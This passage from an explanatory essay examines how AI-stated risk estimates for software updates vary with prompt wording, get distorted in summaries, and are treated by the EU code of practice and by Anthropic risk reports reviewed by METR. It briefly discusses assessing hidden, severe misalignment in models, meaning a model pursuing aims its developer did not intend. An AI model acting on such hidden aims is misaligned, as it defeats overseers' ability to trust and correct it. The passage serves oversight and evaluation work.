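An engineer who tries several wordings and reports only the estimate that clears the threshold can defeat the procedure. With the spread in the earlier worked example, an update whose typical estimate is 8% has a 16% chance of an estimate below 5% in one try, 58% in five tries and 82% in ten. Asking about success instead of failure can have a similar effect. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, success wording changed many of the models' answers from "no" to "uncertain". The company can log every call automatically so that discarded answers stay visible, and it can have someone other than the update's author choose the wordings.

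A correct estimate can also mislead when people pass it on without the question it answers. "A 3% chance that this update causes permanent file loss within 30 days" easily becomes "a 3% risk" on a slide, which a reader might take as the risk for the year. But if the company releases such an update every month, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 31%.

Reporting only which side of a threshold an estimate falls on hides how close it was. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes an example from a report written by people. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models,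 calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reporting an AI system's risk estimate of 4.9% as "below threshold" has the same problem.

Summaries can omit a warning entirely. In a small pilot experiment, language models summarized six upbeat status reports that each mentioned one serious problem in passing. One report announced a successful database migration but noted that the nightly backup still copied the old database. A model then read each summary and was asked whether anything needed urgent attention. When the summary instructions were only to summarize, the reading model identified the problem in 38% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 62% with GPT-4o. When the instructions also asked for anything that needed attention, it identified the problem every time.

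Repeated summaries did worse. After GPT-4o-mini had summarized reports four times, down to about 20 words, the problem still came through in 25% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the problem more often, but with the backup report the final answer sometimes called it low urgency because the old database was still running, even though that did not protect the new data. These percentages are only a rough guide because the experiment was tiny, the models are old, and more rounds also meant shorter summaries. An easy remedy is for a company to copy the estimate, the question it answers and any warning word for word into each new summary.

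### What to record

A useful record lets someone else repeat the estimate and later check it against the outcome. This one finishes the running example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The update, released as it stands, makes at least one customer file on the company's servers permanently unrecoverable within 30 days |
| Prompts | Full text of both wordings, and of any that the checkers rejected |
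| Model | Exact version, settings and date |
| Estimates | 3% and 8%, each averaged over five runs, with all ten answers attached |
| Spread | 1.03 in log-odds between wordings, standard deviation of 0.3 between runs |
| Base rate | 3 of the last 100 comparable updates |
| Threshold | 5%, from costs of 10 and 190 |
| Other evidence | A rehearsal on copied files, which exposes about 80% of faults, found no loss |
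| Decision | Release, because the estimates are now 0.6% and 1.7% |
| Outcome | No file lost by day 30 |

One outcome can't show whether 3% or 8% was the better estimate, so the record is useful only when combined with hundreds of others. The company should also record whether engineers later find a fault in the updates it holds back.

An overseer who revises an estimate should keep the original on file. METR (2026) does this in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, providing the original and updated versions and an appendix on the differences between them.

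Even people who value openness can easily leave out exact prompts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that others can judge the reasoning. She acknowledges that METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts. For an AI risk estimate, outsiders need the prompt most, because a change of wording may change the number.

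### What regulators and evaluators expect

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets rules for how developers of the most advanced models handle severe risks. These rules wouldn't cover a software company's update, but they show what a regulator accepts as a risk estimate.

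Developers who sign the code agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm. They can give the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. A single score combines probability and severity, so a reader can't tell whether "moderate" means a likely but minor harm or an unlikely but severe one. The matrix and the ranges keep the two separate.

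The code is stricter about how developers use and document the estimate. They must define measurable risk tiers in advance and add a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. They must explain why they consider the risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Their report to the EU's AI Office must describe how they ran and scored each relevant test and include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. They must update the report when the model changes materially and keep their test documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

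Some of these rules are relevant to context effects. The code lists re-running tests under different conditions, including different prompts, as one way to show that a result is valid. Developers must also describe how they use a model to oversee or evaluate other models. But the measure on risk estimation sets no special requirements, such as testing several wordings, for probabilities that an AI system states.

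Anthropic's risk reporting relies mainly on verbal grades. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have hidden, severe misalignment throughout its behavior, where misalignment means pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. The argument rests on four claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether these justify "very unlikely" depends on what the grades mean and how far the claims rest on the same evidence. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, so AI judgment is already part of such reports.

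In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

A low rating is strong evidence of low risk only if the method would probably have given a higher one had the risk been high. Suppose a method answers "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. That answer has a likelihood ratio of only 0.84 for high risk, so it should barely change an overseer's estimate of the risk. An overseer can test an AI system for this problem by asking it to rate past updates that lost data. If it rates most of them as safe, its low rating for a new update is weak evidence that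 the update is safe.

Outsiders often can't make such checks on a developer's claims. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about which one is right.

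Mannix (2026), in *As LLMs spread, quants confront 'lexical risk'*, reports that users in finance also find the uncertainty in generative AI hard to measure.

### Should a stated probability count at all?

A company could avoid context effects by excluding AI-stated probabilities from its release decisions. The best reason to do so is that it is hardest to know how much to trust an estimate when the decision matters most. A new kind of system has no record of failures, so nobody can tell whether its estimates are too low. But a precise number is likely to influence decision-makers even if they know this. It may also displace slower work, such as a rehearsal, that would have revealed more. And anyone can rerun a question until they get a convenient answer, which is much harder to do with a count of past incidents.

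Excluding an AI's risk estimate leaves the decision to people, whose estimates also change with the wording, as the experiments on physicians showed. An overseer can ask a model the same question in ten wordings without it remembering its earlier answers, so its inconsistency is far easier to measure than a colleague's. A large company makes tens of thousands of small changes each day, and often nobody would assess their risk without an AI estimate. In decision theory, free information can't raise the expected loss from a decision if the overseer gives it the right weight, because that weight can be zero.

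The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether the overseer can work out how much weight to give the estimate. For routine updates with hundreds of recorded outcomes, they can, and ignoring the estimate would waste useful information. For an unfamiliar system, a reasonable rule is to let the estimate add checks but never remove them. A high estimate could trigger a rehearsal or a second reviewer, while a low one would leave the normal tests in place. Some of the extra checks will be unnecessary, and the company should count their cost, but an estimate that is too low can't lead the company to release an update that the normal tests would have stopped.
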